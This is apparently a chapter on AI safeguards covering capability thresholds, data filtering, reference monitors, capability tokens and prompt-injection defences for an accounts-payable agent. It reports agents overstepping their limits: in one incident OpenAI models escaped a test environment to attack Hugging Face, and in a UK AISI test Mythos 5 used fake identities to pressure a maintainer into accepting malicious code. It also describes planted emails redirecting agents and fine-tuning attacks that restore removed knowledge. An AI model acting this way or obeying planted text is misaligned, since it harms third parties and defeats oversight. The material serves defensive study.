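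According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that a legal threshold of 10^26 training operations alone could miss capable models, and that it had left the incident at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, if their developers earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes it trains models more efficiently.

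Lowering the compute threshold is only a temporary fix. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third of the previous year's level every year. An ability that first took 3 × 10^26 operations would take 10^26 after one year and about 1.1 × 10^25 after three. A regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would also cover more harmless models.

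Compute still has some use as a measure despite these figures. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's estimates, puts GPT-6 Astra, the only model OpenAI has designated as Critical, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations. That is the highest figure in its database and well above both legal thresholds, so the model would have come to a regulator's attention. But about half of the notable models in the database have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a model is above a threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that would monitor large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more than 10^26 operations, and that the damage to such agreements depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities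 need.

Other simple measures have similar faults. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a model's prediction error after the first stage of training. This loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results on tasks. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may bring risks of its own. He would rather test what the finished model can do and whether it can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI contributes to building its successors. Regulators would then depend on elicitation again, but they could still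 use compute to decide whom to test first.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can try to stop a model from learning an unwanted ability. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering text related to biological weapons out of the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. A simple program flagged documents for removal if they contained at least two terms from a list of specialist biology vocabulary. For some models, a small language model also checked the documents flagged in the data for the last part of training and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

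In the main stage of training, the keyword list removed 8.42% of the documents. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about dangerous biology, and scored at chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities.

They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. An attack of this size took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so a small group could carry one out. A better-funded attacker could train for much longer.

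Filtering failed when the attacker supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models could answer them well when given the relevant summary. An agent with a search tool can find such papers itself, although, as the researchers point out, its user could search for them too.

The experiment also measured only part of the danger, because it used harmless facts that correlate with dangerous knowledge, and small models that the researchers did not train to act as agents. A frontier model might work out some missing facts from the rest of biology, which these tests could not show. Filtering also works better for some subjects than others. A list of specialist terms can separate much of virology from cookery or law, but text that teaches a model to attack software often also teaches it to write and repair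 software.

### Removing an ability after training

Removing an ability from a finished model is cheaper than training a new one. One method, circuit breaking, trains small adjustments that scramble the model's internal activity when it processes dangerous material and leave it unchanged otherwise. O'Brien and colleagues compared circuit breaking with filtering.

| Attack | Filtered data | Circuit breaking |
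|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multiple-choice questions | Knows less than the unfiltered model | Knows slightly less again |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text | Stays ignorant | Knowledge soon returns |
| Fine-tuning on dangerous biology | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Knowledge returns far sooner |
| Supplying the answer in the prompt | Uses it | Mostly fails to use it |
| Fine-tuning and supplying the answer | Uses it | Uses it |

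The second row should worry ordinary users because a company that fine-tunes such a model on its own documents could accidentally undo the safeguard. The pattern suggests that circuit breaking hides knowledge the model still has, whereas filtering leaves much less to recover. Models with both safeguards withstood some attacks better than models with either alone, but none withstood the combined attack in the last row.

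O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology, on the theory that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than gaps in knowledge would be to fill. This worked no better than filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the invented documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

### Release to vetted users

A developer can also leave an ability in the model and decide who may use it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. It then plans to widen access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for people who defend computer systems. Anthropic similarly exempts some trusted users from the filters that block dangerous chemistry and biology.

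Governments can impose such restrictions too. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a directive requiring Anthropic to obtain approval before any foreign national used Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). A rule based on nationality is easy to state, but nationality is a crude guide to intentions. The directive restricts a French security engineer who protects a hospital's systems, but not an American criminal.

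Restricted release limits who may use a model's dangerous abilities, but the model still has them. The developer can give vetted users access without arguing that the model lacks these abilities, but it needs that argument, or a reliable filter, for everyone else. It also has to check people's identities, notice stolen accounts and watch for vetted users who misuse their access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a stronger version, in which a developer could filter dangerous knowledge out of a model and put it in a separate database that only trusted users' sessions can reach. Someone who tricked the model into ignoring its instructions could then extract much less.

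### Public weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Some developers publish them so that anyone can run the model on their own computers. This lets researchers study the model and companies use it without sending data to the developer. But the developer loses control of the model, because people can switch off its filters, use it without being vetted and retrain it, and nobody can recall the copies. Anyone who stole unpublished weights could do the same, which is why both companies' frameworks include security measures.

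Developers of open models therefore have to rely much more on the model being unable to cause harm, and they have to meet a stricter standard in showing this. Their tests should account for fine-tuning by a determined attacker and for tools that do not exist yet, because a published model stays available while the tools around it improve. If a developer later discovers that a model is more dangerous than its tests suggested, it can restrict a closed model the same day but can only warn people about an open one.

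The delay before open models match closed ones gives some protection. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open models tended to trail by six to twelve months. If a closed model crosses a capability threshold first, defenders may have that long to repair the software it can attack before an open model can attack it too. The delay is much less useful in biology, where many vaccines take longer than six months to develop and distribute.

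### Who bears the cost

Removing an ability from a model affects everyone who uses it. A model without detailed virology is safer if a terrorist uses it but less useful to a vaccine laboratory, and the laboratory cannot get the knowledge back by changing a setting. O'Brien and colleagues' finding of no general loss does not rule out a loss for specialists, because average scores reveal little about the few who need exactly what the filter removed. A mistake is also hard to undo, since restoring filtered knowledge properly may require more training for the whole model.

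Safeguards that leave the ability in place also have shared drawbacks. OpenAI warned that Astra's protections might mistake legitimate security work for an attack, and Constantin reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute it needs. By contrast, if the manufacturer withholds permission to edit the supplier register, only its own accounts department is affected, and an administrator can restore the permission in a minute.

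The wide reach of capability limits is also an advantage, because they protect people from customers who set permissions carelessly, and some still work after a model is stolen. They are therefore most suitable for abilities that could kill many people, that few users need, and that can do harm without any step a permission check could block. Helping to make biological weapons fits this description well, but hacking fits it less well because many defenders need the same skills.

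Limiting what a model is able to do is not a suitable defence against supplier fraud. To send $22,800 to the wrong account, an accounts-payable agent has to read an invoice, copy an account number and fill in a payment form, and it needs the same abilities to pay the real pump supplier.

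## Enforcing permissions from outside the agent

Since the manufacturer can't remove the abilities its accounts-payable agent needs, it has to limit what the agent may do with them. As *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) notes, planted text can override a written instruction, so a gate outside the agent has to enforce those limits.

### One payment, from the model to the bank

Suppose the agent has decided to pay for the 38 pumps that arrived. With a well-designed gate, the payment would go through these steps:

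1. The model produces a structured request to pay supplier 4417 the sum of $22,800 for a particular invoice.
2. The harness passes the request to the gate, a separate program that the agent cannot change.
3. The gate identifies the agent from the connection on which the request arrived. It ignores any name in the request, because planted text could lead one agent to pose as another.
4. The gate checks that this agent may order payments, looks up the supplier's account in the register, and compares the amount with the order and the goods receipt.
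5. If every check succeeds, the gate sends the payment to the bank, using a password that the agent never sees.
6. The gate records the request, its decision and the bank's reply, and returns the result to the agent.

The gate does not need to know why the agent wants to pay. It would treat some other requests as follows:

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay supplier 4417 $24,000 | Refuse | The warehouse received goods worth only $22,800 |
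| Pay $22,800 to the account number in the PDF | Refuse | A payment request may name a supplier but not an account |
| Change supplier 4417's bank details | Refuse | The agent has no permission to edit the register |

*Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a working gate called ARM, which puts each request through four layers of checks and stops at the first refusal. Each log entry includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks the chain of fingerprints. The paper is mainly about the information that refusals reveal. If the gate refuses $24,000 and $23,000 but allows $22,800, the agent has learned what the warehouse recorded, and a fraudster who controls the agent may learn it too. The gate could reply only "refused" and keep the reason in its log, but then an honest agent would find it harder to correct a mistake.

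A gate also depends on information from other systems. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing a gate's rules, gives the example of an attacker who has taken over an address directory, so the gate follows its rule correctly but gets the wrong address. Similarly, if someone has already changed the pump supplier's account in the register, the payment gate will send $22,800 to the fraudster and accurately record the payment.

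The gate also needs a rule for payments that may have failed. If the connection to the bank drops just after the gate sends a request, the company may not know whether the money has gone. Agenra counts every attempt it allows against the agent's quota, whatever happens next. This keeps a daily cap reliable, though it may block a legitimate payment later in the day. Agenra's proofs also assume that the gate handles one request at a time. Otherwise, the gate might approve two simultaneous requests when the cap allows only one more payment.

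### Three conditions for a gate

The standard conditions for a gate come from a report to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, called the gate a "reference monitor" and set three conditions:

- The programs that the gate restricts must be unable to tamper with it.
- Every access must go through it.
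- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The third condition supports the other two, because people have to examine the whole gate to be sure that it resists tampering and covers every access. Anderson adds that if a system suspends the checks for some programs, those programs become part of the gate and have to meet the same standard.

Anderson used the conditions to explain why a Honeywell computer of the time was insecure. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own part of memory, but suspended this check whenever the operating system did something on the program's behalf, such as reading a file. The operating system could not itself serve as the gate, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had broken into it several times. Anderson also warned against relying on such testers, because if they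 fail to break in, the owner knows only that they did not find a way.

Many companies have a second language model review an agent's commands before they run, according to *Tether* (2026). This reviewer does not meet Anderson's third condition, because nobody can fully analyse a large language model. It also has to read text that the agent controls, as *Ring-0 by Default* points out, so both models might follow a planted instruction. The reviewer is a behavioural control, though it can still catch many bad commands.

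Even an ordinary gate is harder to build for tools that accept typed commands. *Tether* notes that earlier gates assume each action is a structured request with a known meaning and an explicit target. The payment request fits that description, but a command to run a program called "tidy-up" does not, because the name does not show which files the program will delete. *Tether* presents a gate for agents that work through typed commands. Its rules are written in the proof-checking language Lean so that the rules people have verified are also the ones that run.

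Saltzer and Schroeder, writing three years after Anderson, set out eight principles for protecting information in computers, which they offered as warnings rather than absolute rules. One is least privilege, and two others, simplicity and checking every access, overlap with Anderson's conditions. They were wary of gates that reuse earlier results. If the payment gate checks a supplier in the morning and relies on that result all day, it will keep approving payments after the company suspends the supplier at noon.

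Another principle is to refuse whatever nobody has expressly allowed, because this makes mistakes easier to notice. If the company forgets to add a new supplier to its list of permitted payees, the supplier will soon complain. If the gate instead used a list of forbidden accounts and someone left one out, the company might not notice until the agent had paid that account.

Saltzer and Schroeder also advised against relying on secret rules. This applies strongly to agents, since an agent that knows the payment rules may reveal them to anyone who asks. And they wanted protection that is easy to use, because a manager who has to translate "pay only for what arrived" into an unfamiliar notation will make errors.

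### Access lists and capability tokens

A gate can use an access list, which names everyone who may use the thing it protects. Saltzer and Schroeder compare this to a shop assistant checking a list of credit customers. Or the gate can accept anyone who presents a valid capability token, just as a lock opens for anyone with the right key.

| | Access list | Capability token |
|---|---|---|
| To give permission | Add a name to the list | Hand over a capability token |
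| To withdraw it | Delete the name | Disable every copy, which may be hard |
| To see who has access | Read the list | Find out who holds a copy |
| To let a helper do one job | Add the helper to the list | Pass on a capability token for that job |
| To trace an action | The gate knows who asked | The gate may know only that the capability token was valid |

Withdrawing permission is the best-known difficulty with capability tokens. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, Doe lets Smith read a file and then remembers that it contains something confidential. Smith may have stored copies of the token anywhere and given some to other people. In the simplest system, Doe's only remedy is to destroy the file. A better design sends every request through an intermediate object that Doe controls, so he can cut off all the copies at once. Systems can also mark a token as impossible to copy, but then Smith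 cannot pass it to a program that needs it for his work.

Most real systems combine the two methods. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a first gate that checks a list and issues temporary capability tokens, which a second gate then accepts. The manufacturer could keep a list of agents that may handle invoices. When the pump invoice arrives, the first gate would find the agent on the list and issue a token for one payment of up to $22,800 to that supplier, valid until evening. Changes to the list must also reach the second gate. Otherwise, if the manufacturer takes the agent off the list at noon, a token issued at eleven will keep working until it expires.

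### The confused deputy

Access lists have a subtler weakness, which Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988. The events took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Its customers could use a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into a form the machine can run. A customer could name a file for the compiler to write debugging information to.

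The compiler also kept statistics on its own use in a file in Tymshare's system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the output file for his debugging information, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

The customer had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for two masters and had no way to specify whose permission it was using. Its code was correct when the programmers wrote it, and became wrong when Tymshare gave it the extra permission. Checking for the billing file's name would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files. Tymshare then let the compiler choose between its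 two sets of permissions, but some programs turned out to need more than two.

With capability tokens, the compiler would hold a token for its statistics file, and the customer would have to supply one for the debugging file. A customer without a token for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it. Each token would both identify a file and grant permission to write to it, so the compiler would no longer get the name and the permission from different places.

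The accounts-payable agent is also a deputy. The company gives it permission to make payments, and suppliers send it documents with payment instructions. If it can pay any account, a fraudster can send it a document that names their own. Suppose instead that the purchasing system issues a capability token for each delivery, covering the supplier's registered account and the value of the goods received, and that the agent can pay only by presenting one of these tokens. A fraudster cannot put a valid token in a fake document.

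Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capability tokens and access lists are fundamentally different, not just two ways of writing down the same permissions. They also gave the first formal definition, for programming languages, of what it means to be free of confused deputy attacks.

An agent can still misuse a valid capability token. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested an outside gate for an agent that managed files. The gate rejected all 750 records that were forged, altered, replayed or unsigned. In 1,350 trials, it never let the agent delete a file outside the scope of its capability token. The paper presents these figures as a check that the gate worked as designed, not as an estimate of how well it would withstand new attacks. In 42 further trials, an attacker tried to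 get the agent to act on their behalf within its permitted scope, and in 31 the agent deleted files it was allowed to delete but should have kept.

Hardy's compiler would have used the right capability token every time because its code specified which one to use. A language model holding capability tokens for 50 suppliers might choose the wrong one. The accounts department can reduce this risk by giving the agent only the capability token for the invoice it is working on.

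### A team of agents on a verified kernel

In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) built this kind of protection into the lowest layer of a computer's software. seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls what every other program can reach. Klein and colleagues verified it in 2009, and later proofs show that each program can read and change only what its capability tokens allow. These later proofs apply to particular configurations and assume that the hardware works correctly.

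Agent software often runs all the agents and tools as one program, so an attacker who takes over one agent gains the permissions of them all. Alhindi put each agent and each tool in a separate compartment with its own memory and, at the start, no access to the others. The kernel blocks an agent's call to a tool unless the agent holds a capability token for a channel to that tool. A tool with several functions can have a separate channel for each. The kernel also gives the tool a number that identifies the calling agent. The agent can't change this number, so it can't, for example, approve a payment in another agent's name.

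Agents pass work to each other through areas of shared memory. Each link between two agents has one area for tasks and one for replies, and each agent can write to only one of the two. Every agent has its own allowance of processor time, and a tool's work counts against the agent that called it. An agent that floods the bank tool with requests therefore slows down only itself. A supervisor program can stop one agent while the others keep working. The language model runs outside this system, and the agents reach it through a relay that carries text both ways but cannot call any tool.

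Alhindi's example is an accounts-payable team with five agents and five tools. The coordinator divides up the user's request, and the other four agents read email, check invoices, approve payments and make them. A payment needs both the approval agent and the payment agent, following another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, that a sensitive action should need two keys. Including the supervisor and the programs that run the network and other devices, the system has 22 compartments and 43 channels. Nobody can add a channel or a link after the system starts, so a complete list of the team's permissions exists before any agent runs.

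Alhindi used that list to check the team as a whole. The check extends the Rule of Two, a Meta guideline that an agent should have at most two of three properties: it reads untrusted text, it can see private data, and it can change something or send something out. Each agent in the team follows the rule on its own, but text from one agent can influence another, so the check maps which agents can pass text to which others. It then finds every agent that untrusted text can reach and every agent that private data can reach. The team breaks the rule if any agent in both groups can change something.

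| Agent | What it can do | Alone | In the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Read supplier email | Keeps the rule | Keeps the rule |
| Invoice | Read orders and receipts; write to the ledger | Keeps the rule | Breaks it |
| Coordinator | See the bank's status; change the list of payees; stop agents; write to the ledger | Keeps the rule | Breaks it |
| Approval | Read the company's records; approve payments; write to the ledger | Keeps the rule | Breaks it |
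| Payment | See the bank's status; make payments; write to the ledger | Keeps the rule | Breaks it |

Text from an email can pass from the email agent to the invoice agent and on to the coordinator. The invoice agent also writes notes in the ledger, a shared record of who did what, so the text can reach the approval and payment agents that way. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that anything users share can carry information between them.

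Alhindi fixed the team by replacing the email agent with a small program with no language model. The program passes on only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier from each email, so no agent reads anything else that the sender wrote. This works because the team needs only those fields. A team that summarises customers' complaints has to read the complaints, so its designer would have to remove private data or the power to act from the agents that the text can reach.

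Alhindi then sent both teams a malicious email. It appeared to come from a real supplier and contained a genuine invoice, a claim that the supplier had changed banks, and a note telling any AI assistant to update the account. In 40 runs of the original team, the note reached the coordinator 23 times, and the coordinator changed the supplier's account 7 times. In one run, the coordinator also replaced the accounts of two other suppliers. No payment went to the wrong account, because the team had already approved each invoice with the old account, but the next payment would have gone to the new one.

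In 40 runs of the corrected team, no part of the note reached any agent. By the rule of three, those runs alone can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 7%. The map gives a much stronger reason for confidence, because it shows that the email's text cannot reach the coordinator as long as the new program passes on only the fields it should.

### What the kernel stopped and what it let through

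Alhindi also ran single agents on AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. The test gives an agent a task, such as paying a bill, and plants an attacker's instructions in the data that the agent's tools return. Alhindi used its banking and workplace-chat parts, with 249 attacks and 37 tasks without an attack, and ran each three times. One version of the agent could call every function, while the other held capability tokens only for the functions its task needed. Both ran on seL4 and had the same prompt, which listed every function.

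| | All functions | Only the functions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 48% | 7% |
| Tasks completed during an attack | 46% | 43% |
| Tasks completed with no attack | 68% | 58% |

Running the agent on seL4 made little difference by itself, since 52% of attacks succeeded on the ordinary version of the test. The restricted agents tried 2,095 calls to functions they had no permission to use, and the kernel refused every one. Of the 358 attack runs that succeeded against the unrestricted agent, the kernel stopped 233 by refusing a call the attack needed. Another 90 failed without such a refusal, for example because the model did not follow the planted text that time.

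Alhindi reports no significant loss in completed tasks, but the share completed when there was no attack fell by ten percentage points, and 37 tasks are too few to rule out a real loss of that size. Some of this loss may be avoidable, because the model could see functions it had no permission to use, and a task could fail when the model tried one.

In a harsher test, the attacker controlled the agent's code. A script replaced the model and made every call that each attack required. It succeeded in 248 of 249 cases when it could use every function. When only the needed functions were allowed, the kernel blocked 181 of those 248 attacks (73%) and 67 got through.

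This test gives a better idea of what the kernel can guarantee, because its result does not depend on a model. With the script in charge, 27% of attacks succeeded and 73% failed. With a model in charge, only 7% succeeded, because the model often failed to carry out attacks that its permissions allowed. The model was gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that is far behind current ones. A newer model might ignore more of the planted instructions, but might also carry out the ones it follows more competently.

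The protection from outside enforcement depends on how well someone chose the permissions. Alhindi took them from the test's own solution to each task and calls this a best case. A company that sets permissions before it knows the task will probably grant more of them.

Every successful attack used only functions that the task needed. About half of those on the model-driven agent used the payment function to send money to the attacker. The kernel can check whether an agent may send money, but not who will receive it. It also can't detect that the approval agent has approved a false invoice. The payment gate described earlier would stop many such payments by checking the supplier and the amount. Other systems track where each piece of information came from, and could refuse a payment if the recipient's details came from an email.

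The prototype also falls short of Anderson's conditions. Alhindi ran it on a simulated computer in a configuration that seL4's proofs do not cover, and nobody has yet finished verifying the software that sets up the compartments. The company would also have to trust the tools, the device drivers, the relay and whoever wrote the list of permissions. Alhindi did not measure the prototype's speed. Developers may find the system hard to use. In studies of a related technology, developers understood capability tokens in principle but struggled to write working code with them.

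### Whether a permission can spread

Alhindi could check the whole team in advance because the team's permissions never change while it runs. If agents can create other agents and pass on permissions, someone has to work out which agents might end up with each permission. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) showed how hard this can be.

A system's permissions can be described as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use. Each cell lists permissions such as "read" or "own". A fixed set of commands can change the table. For example, one command might let the owner of a file give another user permission to read it. A permission leaks if some sequence of commands can put it in a cell that did not already contain it. When an analyst checks whether a permission can leak, she first leaves out the people she trusts. Otherwise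 the answer will be "yes" whenever a trusted person, such as a finance director, could give the permission away but never would.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no method can answer this question correctly for every system. Their proof uses the table of permissions to simulate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each square of the tape becomes a program in the table, and "own" permissions link each square to the next. Other permissions record the symbols, the machine's position and its current state. Each command carries out one step of the calculation, adding a new program to the table when the machine needs more tape. One permission leaks only if the calculation finishes. A method that could always detect leaks could therefore tell whether any given calculation will finish, which Turing had proved impossible.

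The result still allows reliable answers for restricted systems. If no command can create new users, programs or files, there is a method for determining whether a permission can leak, although the time it needs probably grows exponentially with the size of the system. There is also a method if each command makes only a single change. In that case, with *g* kinds of permission, *s* users and programs, and *o* things in all, the shortest sequence of commands leading up to a leak contains at most *g*(*s* + 1)(*o* + 1) + 1 commands. For 4 kinds of permission, 5 programs and 20 things in all, the limit is 505 commands, so an analyst could in principle try every sequence up to that length.

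In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found and corrected an error in the proof of how hard this single-change case is. The case is too limited for most real systems, because creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes. A more encouraging result also appeared in 1976. According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a particular system in which the time needed to answer the question grows only in proportion to the system's size.

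A company that wants to know in advance where permissions can end up should therefore fix them before its agents start, or allow only the kinds of change it can analyse. Removing permissions is usually safe. In Harrison and colleagues' model, a command can require someone to have a permission but not to lack one, so taking a permission away never makes a new command possible. The manufacturer could let permissions expire at any time but repeat the whole-team check before granting a new one. It would need more care with a rule such as "if no manager has permission to approve payments, the agent may approve them", because removing the last manager's permission would allow the agent to approve payments.

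A system may be unsafe even if no permission can leak. In Alhindi's original team, the coordinator already had permission to change suppliers' accounts, and the email only led it to use that permission. The check had to map where text could travel, as well as who held which permissions, to find that route.

### When the boundary fails

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models exploited a flaw in the boundary of a test environment that OpenAI (2026) had considered highly isolated, then broke into systems at Hugging Face.

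By Anderson's reasoning, every service that an isolated agent can still use is part of the gate if a fault in it could let the agent out. It must be as resistant to tampering as the rest of the gate and simple enough to examine thoroughly. If it can't be, the company should remove it or put another barrier behind it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes new network controls designed so that one compromised program or supporting service is not enough to give a model access to the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI is also using its own models to test these boundaries continuously with simulated attacks.

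A second barrier helps most if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. If a model has a 1% chance of getting past each of two barriers, and the chances are independent, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past both. If both barriers run the same faulty software, its chance of getting past both may still be close to 1%. The bank's own limits on payees and amounts are a good second barrier for the manufacturer, provided that neither the agent nor the payment gate can change them.

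Verified software would not prevent every failure of this kind. OpenAI reported a separate case in which its testing partner Irregular had told the models they had no internet access, but had connected the test environment to the internet by mistake. The invented name of a target happened to match a real web address, and a model attacked the real website. Before each test, someone should therefore try to reach the internet from inside the environment and confirm that the attempt fails.

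## Deciding how much authority to grant

A gate only enforces the limits someone has chosen, and choosing them for an agent is hard. Least privilege requires the company to know which permissions a task needs, but an agent often discovers what it needs while it works.

Suppose the manufacturer lets its accounts-payable agent read invoices, orders and goods receipts, and make a payment only when all three agree. Neither run on the pump invoice could then finish, because the agent could not search older mail for the supplier's promise of a credit or write to the supplier to ask for a corrected invoice. A clerk would have to do the job. Suppose instead that the agent can do everything the accounts department can, including paying any account and editing the supplier register. Both runs would finish, but a fraudster's hidden text could make the agent use the same permissions to redirect a supplier's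 money.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes the same problem with coding agents. A developer who connects an agent to GitHub with a common type of access key gives it about 40 tools that work in every project the developer can reach. Sixteen of them can change things, but summarising the open issues in one project takes only two read-only tools. In one reported attack, text planted in a public project led an agent to copy its user's private projects and publish them. A key limited to reading one project would have prevented this, but the developer might next ask the agent to fix a fault in the code, which requires permission to change it.

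### Internet access in the UK AISI test

People can also grant too much authority because they think about why an agent needs a permission and overlook what else it allows. This happened in UK AISI's July 2026 cybersecurity test, in which agents attacked simulated networks. The institute gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools.

AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such acts, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into someone else's public GitHub project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later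 agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The institute found no resulting real-world harm.

The agents already had internet access, so they did not break out of their sandbox. The institute had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous activity, to measure the most the models could do. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the intended scope, but agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. The public does not get the models in this form, so 10 in 122 is not an estimate of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

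Downloading tools requires much less authority than the agents had. The institute could have put a collection of tools on an internal server, though an agent that needed a different tool could not have downloaded it. It could instead have allowed access to only a short list of websites. But if GitHub had been on the list, the gate would also have had to distinguish downloading a tool from creating an account or posting code.

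AISI is now building finer network controls into these tests, and staff must justify internet access each time. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action during a test. The unsanctioned acts began on 25 July, but the institute discovered them only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected traffic through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

### Permissions by role

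The simplest way to set an agent's permissions is to give it the ones that come with a job, as companies do with new employees. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how much unneeded authority this grants. The study used 600 tasks from an invented company with six departments. Each task had a label listing which of 15 permissions it needed, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. The riskiest permissions counted three times as much as the safest.

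Limiting each agent to its department's permissions cut the weighted total by 28% compared with an agent holding all 15. Noyan then added a small language model that predicted from the task description which permissions the task needed. Together, the two limits cut the total by 84%.

That figure makes the method look better than it is, because it counts every permission removed, including those the task needed. An agent with no permissions would score 100%. The combined system withheld at least one necessary permission in 23 of the 100 test tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, withheld a necessary permission less often than the small model at the same setting (11% of tasks, compared with 21%), but granted an unnecessary one more often (42%, compared with 23%). No version of either model met the standard for practical use that Noyan had set before the experiment, which included withholding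 necessary permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks.

Both models had only the task description to work from, and "Process today's invoices" does not indicate that one delivery will be two pumps short. Noyan also warns that the small model will grant too much authority if an attacker can alter the description. The manufacturer should therefore not use the subject line of a supplier's email as the task description.

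### Policies written for each task

Permissions based on roles are coarse because the same action can be proper in one task and excessive in another, as *SkillScope* (2026) observes. A company can have a language model write a policy for each task, with rules about amounts and recipients as well as tools. An ordinary program then checks every action against that policy.

In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) tested such a system, Conseca, on 20 office tasks involving files and email. They also planted an email asking the agent to forward security messages to another employee.

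| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked improper forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: anything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: no changes of any kind | 0 | Yes |
| Written for each task by Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The task counts are averages over five trials. Conseca was about as useful as the loose fixed policy, but it stopped the forwarding that the loose policy allowed. It permitted forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. This is an early demonstration with 20 invented tasks and one planted email, so it provides little evidence of how often Conseca would fail in an office.

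The model that writes Conseca's policies never receives the contents of emails, so text planted in them cannot influence it. It receives the user's request and details that outsiders are unlikely to control, such as file names. But it cannot write a good policy for a request such as "do what my manager's email asks", because that policy would depend on the email's contents.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the model that writes the policy read such material but restricts what it can change. The model writes an initial policy from the user's request alone, and may propose changes as the agent learns more. A change takes effect immediately if the new policy allows no tool request that the old one did not. Any other change needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, checks this by looking for a request that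 the new policy allows and the old one does not.

For the pump invoice, the initial policy might let the agent read the company's records and pay supplier 4417 up to $24,000. When the goods receipt shows 38 pumps, the policy writer lowers the limit to $22,800, and the change takes effect at once. If hidden text in the PDF then leads the policy writer to allow a payment to a new account, the solver detects that the policy now permits more than it did before and holds the change for approval.

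Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, the prompt injection test that Alhindi also used, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. On both tests, the agents completed about as many tasks as they did without Progent. The agent and the policy writer both used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

These results mainly measure how well the model wrote policies. To represent a careless user, Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion automatically, so the solver's warnings had no effect. Fewer attacks succeeded on AgentDojo when the system refused every expansion, and none succeeded when a careful person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so this person would have had few to review.

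### When the policy writer is wrong

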